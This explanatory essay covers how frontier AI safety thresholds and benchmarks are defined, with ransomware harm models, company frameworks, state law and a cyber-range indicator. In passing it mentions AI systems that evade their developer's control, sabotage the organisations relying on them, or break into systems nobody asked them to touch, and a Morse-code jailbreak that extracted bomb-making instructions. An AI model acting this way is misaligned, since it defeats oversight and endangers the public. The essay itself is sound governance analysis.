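# Safety benchmarks and thresholds for frontier AI: why they are hard to define and validate

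## The parts of a safety threshold

A safety threshold for artificial intelligence (AI) is a line that a developer or government draws before a model exists, together with a duty that applies once a model crosses it. The duty may be to add safeguards, restrict who can use the model, or stop training. These thresholds concern frontier models, which *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines as highly capable general-purpose systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Because the most advanced models change over time, a model can stop being a frontier model without changing itself.

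Developers measure a model against a threshold by testing it, often with a safety benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks or prompts with a scoring rule. One benchmark might score the share of forty hacking puzzles that a model solves, and another the share of several hundred requests for help with crimes that it refuses. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the field by more than 100 experts, that companies and governments partly rely on such tests for highly consequential release decisions, and that the tests vary a lot in quality.

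There are at least three reasons to set thresholds early. First, protection takes time to build. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives this reason, since defences against weapons-related misuse or serious cyberattacks can need long preparation. It was published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Second, a company with a finished model has a strong incentive to find its risks acceptable, and Koessler and colleagues want companies to write down the criterion before they know the result. Third, an early threshold can win support from people who agree on little else. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) observes that someone who expects dangerous capabilities very soon and someone who expects them never can both accept a rule that applies only if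 they appear. Sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul in 2024 to set thresholds. Bengio and colleagues count 12 that published or updated a safety framework in 2025, which is a policy that names a company's thresholds and its responses to them.

### Four steps, with ransomware as the example

A usable threshold needs a level of harm people will tolerate, a description of the capability that would push harm past that level, an indicator that detects the capability, and a rule for acting on the result. Each part depends on the one before it.

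Ransomware makes a manageable example. Criminals break into a company's network, encrypt its files and demand money to unlock them. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, build models of nine kinds of cyberattack, this one included, and in each of them the expected harm comes from four factors:

yearly harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

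The chance of success is itself a product, because in these models an attacker has to get through every step of the attack.

In an example with invented numbers, a hundred criminal groups each attempt 20 attacks a year. An attack has four steps, the groups complete each step half the time, and a successful attack costs the victim $400,000. The chance of success is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25 percent. Out of 2,000 attempts, 125 succeed, causing $50 million in damage a year.

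The first part of a threshold is the tolerable harm. Suppose a government decides that no single model may add more than $25 million a year to that figure. No calculation can produce this number, because it depends on how much harm people will accept in exchange for the model's benefits. At present, developers mostly choose the limit themselves, and Bengio and colleagues found no established way to validate that choice before a release.

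The next part is the capability. Suppose the model helps only with the initial break-in, and the other three steps still succeed half the time. The yearly damage is then $100 million multiplied by the success rate of the break-in. At the original rate of 50 percent, the damage is $50 million, and at 75 percent it reaches the $75 million limit. So the dangerous capability is the ability to get these groups into a typical company network three times out of four.

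An AI model that let each group launch twice as many attacks, without making them more skilled, would raise the damage to $100 million, and a threshold that covered only the break-in rate would miss it. When Murray and colleagues ran their nine models, all four factors contributed to the increase in harm from AI, and none was the main contributor throughout.

The third step is the indicator, where the reasoning gets weaker. Nobody can measure the break-in rate directly, since that would mean giving criminals the model and counting their victims, so testers use substitutes. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes several, including "capture the flag" puzzles and cyber ranges. In the puzzles, the model must break into a small practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Cyber ranges imitate a whole company network but usually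 have no defenders. The most direct substitute is a controlled trial, which compares people who have the model with people who have only ordinary tools such as a search engine. The difference in the two groups' results is the model's uplift.

Murray and colleagues rely partly on puzzles from Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks whose difficulty is roughly measured by the time the fastest human team needed. A developer in the ransomware example might therefore use as its indicator whether the model solves half of the tasks that took the fastest team more than two hours. Someone then has to argue that a model with this score would also raise the break-in rate to 75 percent. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) is an attempt to make developers spell out that argument, starting with a model of the risk and moving to a "proxy task", then to the test conditions, and finally to the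 result. Even then, one score will rarely be sufficient evidence. The Frontier Model Forum recommends judging from several tests together, but concedes that it is unclear which combination would be enough.

Quick tests are easier than the real task, so failing one is more informative than passing it. A model that cannot answer textbook questions about network security is unlikely to guide a novice through an attack, but many people who can answer those questions could not carry out the attack. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, ran into this problem with biology. After its models began passing most of the tests it could run quickly, Anthropic (2026) reported that it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but that the results gave no strong argument that the risk was high either. It calls this the "zone of ambiguity".

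The last part is the decision rule. In the example, the rule might be that if the model solves half of the hard tasks, only vetted security firms may use it until the developer has working safeguards against criminal use. A careful developer would act at a score somewhat below one half. The Carnegie Endowment recommends such a buffer and warns that a model that seems to lack a capability may show it later with better instructions, further training or more tools.

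### Risk, capability and compute thresholds

People use the word "threshold" for lines at different points in this chain, which causes a good deal of confusion. The Frontier Model Forum defines a risk threshold as an explicit limit on the estimated risk from deploying a model, usually with both a probability and an amount of harm. The $25 million in the example is a risk threshold. A capability threshold is an ability at which a model may pose an unacceptable risk without added protections, such as the ability to get criminals into three networks out of four. A compute threshold is a set amount of training computation. The European Union's AI Act, for example, classes a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

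Compute is the easiest of these to measure but the least directly related to harm. Regulators took an interest in it because more computation has tended to produce more capable models. However, better algorithms can make a small model dangerous, and a large model may be harmless. The Frontier Model Forum would use compute only as a first filter to select models for closer study, as would Koessler and colleagues.

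Risk thresholds, by contrast, concern what people care about, and they allow comparison. A limit in dollars or deaths can apply equally to cyberattacks and biological weapons, whereas it is hard to judge whether a given hacking skill is as dangerous as a given virology skill. But risk estimates are unreliable, and a company that must stay under a limit has a reason to produce low ones. Koessler and colleagues therefore propose that regulators or companies first set a risk threshold, use it to work out where the capability thresholds should lie, and then base most of their decisions on the capability thresholds. The ransomware calculation uses this approach.

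Capability thresholds are the most common type in developers' frameworks, and most of those for cyberattacks are variations on two ideas. The Frontier Model Forum describes these as a model that significantly helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and a model that can carry out a whole attack without human help. The Forum admits that developers have no agreed meaning for "significantly". A few frameworks start from outcomes instead. The company lists the disasters it will not accept, describes how someone might use a model to cause each one, and then tests whether the model's help would be decisive.

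### If-then commitments

Most safety frameworks connect the capability to the decision rule with a conditional promise. If a model has a certain capability, the developer will delay release or further development until certain safeguards are in place. In a detailed example from the Carnegie Endowment, the promise applies to a model that could advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance, for instance above 10 percent, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. This hypothetical person probably has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no relevant expertise. The developer of such a model may offer it only in ways that reliably prevent a determined person from getting such advice, and must store the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) where terrorists would be highly unlikely to get them.

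According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), developers typically apply two thresholds in sequence. The first, an enabling capability threshold, marks the point at which a model could contribute to extreme harm if it were released without safeguards. The developer then uses a second threshold to judge whether the model with its safeguards is safe enough to deploy or train further. Crossing the capability threshold therefore does not by itself make a release unacceptable.

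Murray and colleagues object that the procedure never measures risk. A developer can report that its model crossed a capability threshold and that the required safeguards are running, without knowing whether the expected damage fell by a tenth or by nine tenths. This objection seems right, and the problem comes from skipping the first step of the chain. A company that starts with a capability and never sets a figure for tolerable harm cannot show that its safeguards are sufficient.

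Other weaknesses have emerged in practice. Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023 and rewrote it in February 2026. The company credits the if-then form with pushing it to build stronger safeguards, but it also found capability levels "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, describe a perverse incentive for a company not to declare that its model has crossed a line when doing so would trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause. The 2026 version dropped the implied promise to pause, kept some protections that Anthropic will maintain whatever its competitors do, and turned several of the more demanding ones into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, still has a separate chapter for those recommendations.

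### What a test can be a test of

The indicator in the ransomware example measures what a model can do. Two other properties matter for safety and need separate tests. One is whether the model tends to use a dangerous ability, for example by breaking into a system that nobody asked it to touch. Researchers often call this the model's propensity. The other is how well the safeguards hold when someone tries to get past them.

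A model's capability, behavior and safeguards can vary independently. A model may solve every hacking puzzle and still be safe to offer, if it stays within its instructions and its safeguards stop criminals from using it. A much weaker model may agree to every criminal request but write attack code that does not run, so it behaves badly but poses no great danger for now. Evaluators therefore cannot infer a model's capability from a high refusal rate, or its behavior from a low puzzle score.

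The same model can also change category without any change in its abilities. The Carnegie Endowment points out that anyone with a model's weights can undo its training to refuse harmful requests, so a safeguard test on a company's own service doesn't show what will happen once the weights are public. The Frontier Model Forum reports that, for reasons like this, developers often test a model before adding any safety measures, to see the most it can do; again afterwards, to see how much the measures help; and once more close to release.

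None of these tests can yet prove that a danger is absent. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) makes this point about both capabilities and behaviour. It gives the example of a system that consistently supplied bomb-making instructions to people who asked in Morse code, which researchers discovered only after the system was released.

Three terms from the study of testing help describe what can go wrong. Construct validity is how well a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Predictive validity is how well a score predicts what happens outside the test. Saturation occurs when the best models score so close together, or so near the maximum, that a benchmark no longer separates them. Cybench could fall short for the ransomware developer in any of these ways. Models might score well by remembering published solutions, their scores might have little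 connection with success against real companies, or every new model might solve all of the tasks.

### Why aviation is different

Other industries have made numerical risk thresholds work, and aviation is the usual comparison. Under American rules, failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. A single aircraft would take about 114,000 years of continuous flight to reach a billion hours, so engineers calculate the probability instead of measuring it directly, using long records of how often similar parts have failed. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours, so an aircraft that needs only one of them meets the limit.

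The inputs for that calculation don't exist for frontier AI. The Frontier Model Forum cites the lack of historical data and the possibility of unprecedented failures. A language model also has no list of parts with known failure rates, and it has a far wider range of uses than an aircraft. Aviation's methods deal mainly with accidents, whereas people who want to use a language model to do harm deliberately look for weaknesses the testers missed.

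Records are also hard to build up because the models change so quickly. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to test whether its models help people with biological work, and found that more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

The rest is mostly expert judgement. To connect benchmark scores with real attacks, Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity specialists to estimate, for one scenario, how the number of attackers, their attempts, their success and the damage they caused would change as models solved harder tasks. The specialists gave two rounds of estimates with a discussion in between, and their estimates differed more as the tasks got harder. For the other scenarios, language models made the estimates in place of experts. Murray and colleagues published all the figures so that others could dispute them, and advised against using the exact numbers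 to make decisions.

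## How much harm to tolerate

The $25 million limit in the ransomware example is hypothetical, but Koessler and colleagues point out that every model release carries some risk, so AI companies really do choose how much to accept whenever they release one. A company might, for example, be accepting a 0.01 percent increase in the chance that a malicious person acquires a biological weapon. But companies don't appear to have clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm they will accept.

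### Two ways to use a risk threshold

Besides making the choice visible, a written limit attaches a consequence to a risk estimate that a company might otherwise ignore. It also lets a regulator demand a result without specifying the safeguards, which helps when the best safeguards may change every year. But the regulator then has to check the company's estimates and may need to produce its own.

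Koessler and colleagues describe two ways to apply such a limit. In the direct approach, which most other industries use, a company estimates the risk of a planned release and compares it with the limit. If the estimate is too high, the company adds safeguards and estimates the risk again. In the indirect approach, the limit only determines the capability thresholds, as in the ransomware calculation. American nuclear regulators similarly use general safety goals to decide what to require of power plants.

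For now, Koessler and colleagues would rely mainly on the indirect approach, because they consider capability tests much less uncertain than risk estimates. Risk is harder to estimate partly because companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments hold the intelligence about terrorists and criminals. A direct limit could still serve as a backstop in case a capability threshold is set at the wrong level. A company that exceeded the limit might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests, but the release would not be blocked automatically.

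The indirect approach still needs a risk estimate, since somebody has to judge how much harm a given capability would cause. But they can make that judgment before a particular product is waiting for approval, which gives outsiders time to object.

### Limits in other industries

Koessler and colleagues collected limits from several industries.

| Industry | What the limit covers | Limit |
|---|---|---|
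| US aviation | A failure that prevents safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion per flight-hour |
| UK nuclear power | Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year, broadly acceptable below 1 in a million |
| Dutch nuclear power | An accident that kills 10, 100 or 1,000 people | 1 in 100,000, 1 in 10 million or 1 in a billion per year |
| UK transport of dangerous substances | An accident that kills 1,000 people | Unacceptable at 1 in 10,000 per year, acceptable at 1 in a million |
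| Swiss fixed installations and tunnels | An accident that kills 1,000 people | Unacceptable at 1 in a billion per year, acceptable at 1 in 100 billion |

Many regulators use a pair of limits like the British nuclear ones. When a risk falls between the two limits, a company must keep reducing it until the cost of doing more would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. The Dutch rule also requires an accident that kills ten times as many people to be a hundred times less likely.

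An AI regulator couldn't simply copy one of these numbers. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the acceptable probability in British transport is 100,000 times the Swiss figure. Regulators can also base a limit on the risks people already accept in ordinary life, such as driving, or on a comparison of costs and benefits. In a systematic attempt at the second, maritime regulators calculated how much benefit aviation produces for each death it risks, using company revenue as the measure, and applied the same ratio to shipping. Koessler and colleagues think AI may need a cost-benefit analysis of its own, but warn that revenue would miss many of the benefits, including fundamental scientific advances.

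### What an AI limit would require

Suppose a regulator applied the figure of one in a million per year to the chance that a model leads to a biological attack. To check compliance, someone would have to estimate how many groups will try to build a weapon, how often they would succeed without the model, how much it would help them, and how often its safeguards would block that help.

In an invented example, ten groups attempt an attack each year, each with a one in 10,000 chance of success, and the model doubles that chance. The model then adds about one in 1,000 to the yearly probability of a successful attack. To reduce this to about one in a million, the safeguards would have to stop all but one in every 1,000 groups that seek the model's help. If there are a hundred groups instead of ten, the same safeguards would leave the added risk ten times too high. A developer could test the safeguards,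 but it can't determine the number of groups with a laboratory test.

To keep a company from choosing convenient inputs, Koessler and colleagues suggest having a different assessor evaluate each stage of the attack, from the initial idea to the release of the weapon, so that no one assessor could easily influence the total.

The regulator would also have to decide what unit, period and area the limit covers. Aviation limits apply per flight-hour and nuclear limits per reactor-year, but AI has no obvious equivalent. If the limit applies to each model and twenty models just meet it, the combined risk could be about twenty in a million. A twelve-month period would suit a company's business cycle, but developing a biological weapon can take several years, so the harm might come after the period ends. American nuclear regulators consider the population within 50 miles of a plant, but people can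 use a model to cause harm anywhere in the world.

When Britain's Health and Safety Executive explained the risks of nuclear power to the public, it acknowledged that many experts had thought such numbers too uncertain to use, and that some still did. It published them anyway because it believed people should have an accurate account of major industrial risks and how companies control them. That seems a good reason to publish AI risk estimates too, but a weaker reason to base release decisions on them, since AI has no comparable failure records.

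### Catastrophe in American state law

California and New York have put figures for catastrophic harm into law. California's SB 53 (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

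- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

The amended text of New York's RAISE Act, from the New York State Senate, contains the same definition. The governor signed the amendment in March 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

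These definitions specify how severe the harm must be but, unlike the nuclear limits, set no acceptable probability for it. A model with a one in ten chance of contributing to 60 deaths and a model with a one in 10,000 chance might both pose a "foreseeable and material" risk, and neither law sets a probability cutoff to distinguish them. SB 53 leaves large developers to define their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

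The number of victims also changed. An earlier draft of SB 53 set it at more than 100, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. New York's December 2025 version set it at 100 or more deaths, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). New York then adopted California's figure. A shared figure is easier for companies that operate in both states, but it doesn't show that 50 is the right number. Every year, California's Department of Technology must review how SB 53 defines the models and developers it covers, but it doesn't have to review the harm figure.

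### Disputes over the figures and the causes

Companies and governments use very different numbers to define a catastrophe. Anthropic's first safety framework, from 2023, gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples. Britain's National Risk Register, which the Frontier Model Forum cites for comparison, sets the minimum at more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, objects that Anthropic gave no rigorous justification for its figures. Without a justification, a company could argue for a higher death threshold so that its model falls into a less regulated category. Kasirzadeh wants international working groups of ethicists, economists, AI researchers and policymakers to work out and publish the reasons for a figure.

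Any such threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but a clear one can still be useful. Kasirzadeh's other objection, about causes, is harder to dismiss. Anthropic counted only devastation "directly caused by an AI model", which could exclude a war that grew out of an AI arms race, or a slow loss of trust in democratic institutions after years of AI-written misinformation. Several models could also cause a disaster together even if each is below the threshold.

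SB 53 covers some indirect harm, because a model can "materially contribute" to harm without being its direct cause. But the harm must come from a single incident, which leaves out gradual damage. In the ransomware example, 3,000 separate attacks at $400,000 each would cost $1.2 billion, and arguably none of them would count.

Practical reasons favor a narrow definition. The Frontier Model Forum reserves safety frameworks for harms that are severe, have a credible cause, and could happen too quickly to stop or reverse. It expects companies to manage other risks through their ordinary policies. Koessler and colleagues argue that an enormous number of cases would qualify if every contribution to harm counted. Under their narrower approach, a threshold might cover harm to users and harm by malicious people but leave out workers who lose their jobs to automation. Kasirzadeh concedes that predicting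 long causal chains would be extremely complex.

This is a reasonable defence of treating slow harms separately, provided that somebody limits them, but it doesn't cover combinations of models. An attacker who uses one model to plan and another to write code can strike just as suddenly as an attacker who needs only one.

### Compared with what?

For risks that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues would usually limit the marginal risk, meaning the harm a model adds. They would set the limit as an absolute amount rather than a percentage, because a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5 percent rise in deaths from shark attacks. The baseline is hard to choose. It could be the world before current AI systems or today's world, which already includes rivals' models.

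Suppose ransomware caused $50 million in damage in 2023, and a careless company has since released a model that raised the figure to $80 million. A second company has built a model that would help criminals just as much. If the baseline is fixed at 2023, the second model counts as adding $30 million in damage, which exceeds the $25 million limit. It adds nothing if the baseline is today's damage, because criminals already have an equally good tool.

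The best argument for today's baseline is that it measures what the second company's decision would change. If that company holds its model back, it prevents no attacks, legitimate users lose a useful product, and the careless company gains customers. The Frontier Model Forum also notes that threats change over time for reasons unrelated to AI, so a baseline from 2023 gradually becomes less accurate.

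One argument for a fixed baseline is that it limits the total increase in damage. Suppose five companies in turn each release a model that adds $20 million to yearly losses. If each model is compared with the losses just before its release, none exceeds the $25 million limit, but yearly losses rise from $50 million to $150 million. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep". Measured against the 2023 figure, the second release would exceed the limit. A fixed baseline also stops the least careful company from setting the standard for everyone else. Koessler and colleagues worry about companies counting even the models they *expect* from rivals, since each company could then justify its own recklessness by predicting that its rivals will be reckless too.

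Some companies have tried to combine the two. As of June 2025, OpenAI's framework allowed it to relax its safeguards if a rival had released a similarly capable model without comparable protections. OpenAI first had to confirm that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it had to announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. Anthropic tested its models against a fixed 2023 baseline before adding safeguards, but it too reserved the right to reconsider its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without them.

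The main complaint about a fixed baseline is that it puts a careful company at a disadvantage if that company adopts it alone. This complaint mostly no longer applies if a government imposes the same baseline on every developer, so a fixed baseline seems better suited to laws than to voluntary policies. SB 53 already takes a similar approach on one point. A developer may disregard the risk from information that is publicly available elsewhere, but only if the other source is not itself a foundation model, the broad class of AI models that includes chatbots. So a developer cannot excuse dangerous advice from its chatbot by pointing out that a rival's chatbot gives the same advice.

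### Who should decide

Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate choice to set a limit, because the public bears the harm. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) also argues that companies must not decide alone what is safe enough. It compares AI with food and medicines, where manufacturers are not the sole judges of their own products. It calls for governments, academics and civil society to help set the thresholds, with safety margins to allow for uncertainty.

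Experts broadly share that view, according to *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. In September and October 2024, Schuett and colleagues invited 379 people, most from an expert network of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the rest AI researchers outside it. The 166 who took part rated up to 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and 116 finished the survey. A separate public consultation drew 45 participants.

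The experts agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (an average of 1.56) and that conflicts of interest can influence how people set them (1.54). They firmly rejected thresholds set by companies alone (−1.43), and mildly rejected thresholds set by governments alone (−0.42). They preferred panels that include companies, governments, academics, civil society and the people affected (1.08).

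Respondents agreed less on how to use the thresholds. They were most divided over whether some thresholds should depend on training compute, followed by whether to use capability thresholds to decide on pausing development. They wanted risk thresholds to inform release decisions (an average score of 1.22), but the average was exactly zero on whether exceeding one should strictly rule out a release. Expert opinion, limits from other industries and cost-benefit analysis each received lukewarm support, at around 0.6, as ways to set risk thresholds.

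Respondents from companies were also less supportive of the indirect approach. When asked whether capability thresholds should follow from risk thresholds, they averaged −0.08, compared with 0.70 for everyone else. Only about a fifth of respondents worked in the private sector, so this gap is suggestive at best. Schuett and colleagues also warn that the survey never asked whether thresholds are a good idea, which may have made thresholds seem more popular than they are. The survey also didn't ask anyone to name an acceptable level of risk.

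## Company thresholds and an attempt to derive a common one

Without an agreed limit on harm, each developer writes its own thresholds, which outsiders struggle to compare. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the wording of Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's thresholds and tries to derive common minimums for three dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A company could still set a stricter threshold, but everyone would use the same test to decide when the minimum applied.

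The companies keep revising their frameworks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on July 8, and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, reached version 3.1 on April 17. Anterola and colleagues published on July 20 but quote slightly older versions of both. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has been in its second version since April 2025. After a summer in which it had to slow some of its training to improve security, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" the framework.

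### What the companies have written

OpenAI has two levels in each area, High and Critical. The table sets its thresholds beside the nearest equivalents from the other two companies.

| Danger | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, lower level | "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices (High) | uplift for "low to medium resourced actors" that adds harm "at severe scale" |
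| Biology, upper level | "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" behind novel weapons | help an expert develop a "highly dangerous novel threat vector" (Critical) | none |
| Cyber, lower level | none | remove "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" (High) | "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to add harm at severe scale |
| Cyber, upper level | none | attack "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help (Critical) | none |
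| AI research, speed | "double the rate of progress" | a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (Critical) | progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" |
| AI research, labour | replace all of the company's researchers and research engineers | an assistant for every researcher (High) | "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" |

OpenAI's threshold refers to an assistant with the skills of a mid-career research engineer. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 text, notes that OpenAI had not yet specified what it would do about a model at the Critical level.

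The companies also track different dangers. Google has an experimental threshold for models that can manipulate people's beliefs on a large scale, and Anthropic has one for AI systems that could sabotage the organizations relying on them. In April, Google added lower "tracked" levels, including one for models that create a material risk of weapons attacks with "significant but not severe harm".

None of this wording depends on the legal definition of catastrophe in California and New York. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" in its ordinary sense and deals with the statutes in separate documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers legal compliance, likewise allows for a different definition in the company's Preparedness Framework.

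### How one model can get different verdicts

OpenAI defines its cyber thresholds by what a model can do, while Google defines its threshold by the harm that would follow. Suppose a model can break into reasonably well-defended company networks on its own, but defenders use similar models to find and fix weaknesses before criminals can exploit them. The model has the abilities described in OpenAI's High threshold, but it may not add harm "at severe scale", so it may stay below Google's.

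The baselines differ too. OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with one who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Google's baseline is a world without generative AI, and the baseline for Anthropic's upper biological threshold is a world with only the best models of 2023. The thresholds also cover different users. A trained biologist with no money is a "low resourced" actor but not a novice, so a model that helped only such people might cross Google's lower threshold but not OpenAI's.

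The cost of running a model can determine whether it crosses a company's threshold for AI research. Anthropic's threshold covers a model that replaces its researchers at up to five times the human cost, whereas Google's requires approximately comparable costs. A model that could do all the work at three times the human cost would therefore cross Anthropic's threshold but probably not Google's.

The clearest real case comes from April 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High for cyber capability, added safeguards and started a program of vetted access. Mythos Preview did better on the most relevant test, and Anterola and colleagues judge that it also met OpenAI's definition of High. But Anthropic's framework required no response to this capability, because it has no cyber threshold. An earlier version listed cyberattacks as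 a possible danger but put off choosing a threshold, and the February 2026 rewrite dropped the category. Anthropic can still take precautions, and it added a sentence in April saying so, but outsiders have no written commitment against which to judge what it does.

The gap is wider at the upper level. In August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that its forthcoming model Astra had reached the Critical threshold. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach it. An equally capable model from Google or Anthropic could not receive the same rating because neither company has a corresponding level.

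### What "significant" leaves open

Most of the thresholds depend on words of degree such as "significantly", "meaningful", "sufficient" or "substantially". Suppose 2 in 100 novices can complete a dangerous laboratory task with a search engine, and 4 in 100 can complete it with a model. The model doubles the success rate, but only two more people succeed. If the numbers are 40 and 60 instead, twenty more people succeed, though the success rate rises by only half. Either result could count as significant help. A statistical test doesn't settle the question, because a large enough trial can detect a trivial difference.

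In its own trials, Anthropic used a numerical threshold, a doubling of people's scores on written laboratory protocols. Anterola and colleagues report that scores rose by a factor of 1.82 with Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 with Opus 4.5, while testers judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and Anthropic gave no margins of error, so nobody can tell whether Opus 4.5 really fell short of doubling scores, or whether Opus 4.6 was really less helpful.

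The vagueness caused a public problem for Anthropic in April 2026. Its upper biological threshold at the time covered models that could "significantly help" well-prepared teams make weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. In its report on Claude Opus 4.7, quoted by Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic conceded that this wording, taken "at face value", described "many models already". It considered that reading too literal and concluded that Opus 4.7 had not crossed the threshold.

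A month later, Anthropic replaced the wording. A model now crosses the threshold if it lets a well-resourced team do, from design to deployment, what would otherwise require recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists. According to the footnotes, "well-resourced" could mean having millions of dollars and the help of recent PhDs from top programs, and the small number of specialists could be in the hundreds.

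The new text is better because people who disagree about a model can at least argue about the same team and the same missing specialist. But Anthropic narrowed the threshold after its models had crossed it on a literal reading. It explained that the old text did not describe the danger it had in mind, which is believable. Still, outsiders can't hold a company to a threshold if the company decides what the words mean after the test.

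The lower biological threshold still uses the word "significantly". So does Anthropic's standard for adequate safeguards, which requires that individuals and small teams not become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. A developer therefore has to rely on the same undefined word to decide when it needs safeguards and whether they are good enough.

### A formula for comparing thresholds

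For biological and cyber misuse, Anterola and colleagues would replace such words with an estimate of expected harm. They start from a shorter version of the product that Murray and colleagues used:

yearly harm = attempts × chance of success × harm per success

For each kind of attack, they calculate this for a world with the model and a world without it, then add up the differences. They multiply the total by a number for the release condition, meaning who can use the model and how. This number is 1 if any paying customer has access and below 1 if users are vetted. It can be above 1 if the weights are downloadable, since anyone can then copy the model and remove its safeguards.

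The model in the ransomware example raised the break-in rate from 50 to 75 percent and so added $25 million a year in damage. If the developer offered the model only to vetted users, and this prevented 90 percent of the added damage, the remaining added damage would be $2.5 million a year.

The formula can put Google's and OpenAI's threshold wording on one scale. It also shows why a capability threshold is incomplete without a release condition, since the same model adds ten times as much harm under one release condition as under the other.

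Evaluators still have to estimate the chance of success from a test. Anterola and colleagues take three criteria for a good indicator from Murray and colleagues. The best models must not already score near the maximum, other evaluators must have repeated the test and found similar results, and the test must resemble the harmful activity. Cybench, the set of 40 hacking puzzles, fails the first criterion because the top score is about 93 percent. CyberGym, which asks models to exploit 1,507 real software flaws, leaves plenty of room for higher scores, but only one study supported it.

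### The 32-step attack

They chose a cyber range that Folkerts and colleagues described in 2026. In it, a model must complete 32 steps to take over a simulated company network. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested successive frontier models on it. This indicator doesn't fully meet the second criterion either, because independent evaluators have not yet replicated the results.

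| Model | Release | Average steps completed | Full completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | about 11 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 |

GPT-4o had a budget of 10 million tokens (the short pieces of text a model reads and writes), and the other models had 100 million. In an earlier evaluation, Mythos Preview had 3 completions in 10 attempts.

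Anterola and colleagues propose that a developer must add stronger safeguards once its model completes the whole attack at a rate distinguishable from zero, as defined by a statistical lower bound. The developer must fix the number of attempts and the harness (the software and tools around the model) in advance and allow 100 million tokens per attempt. Both GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview would have crossed this threshold in April, so both companies would have had to add stronger safeguards at the same time.

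They chose zero because it is easier to defend than, say, 5 percent. No model released before 2026 had finished the attack, so the first completion marks a real change in what models can do, and a company can't complain that the figure was picked to catch its product. They also note that the threshold singles out the same models that OpenAI and the British institute had identified on other grounds.

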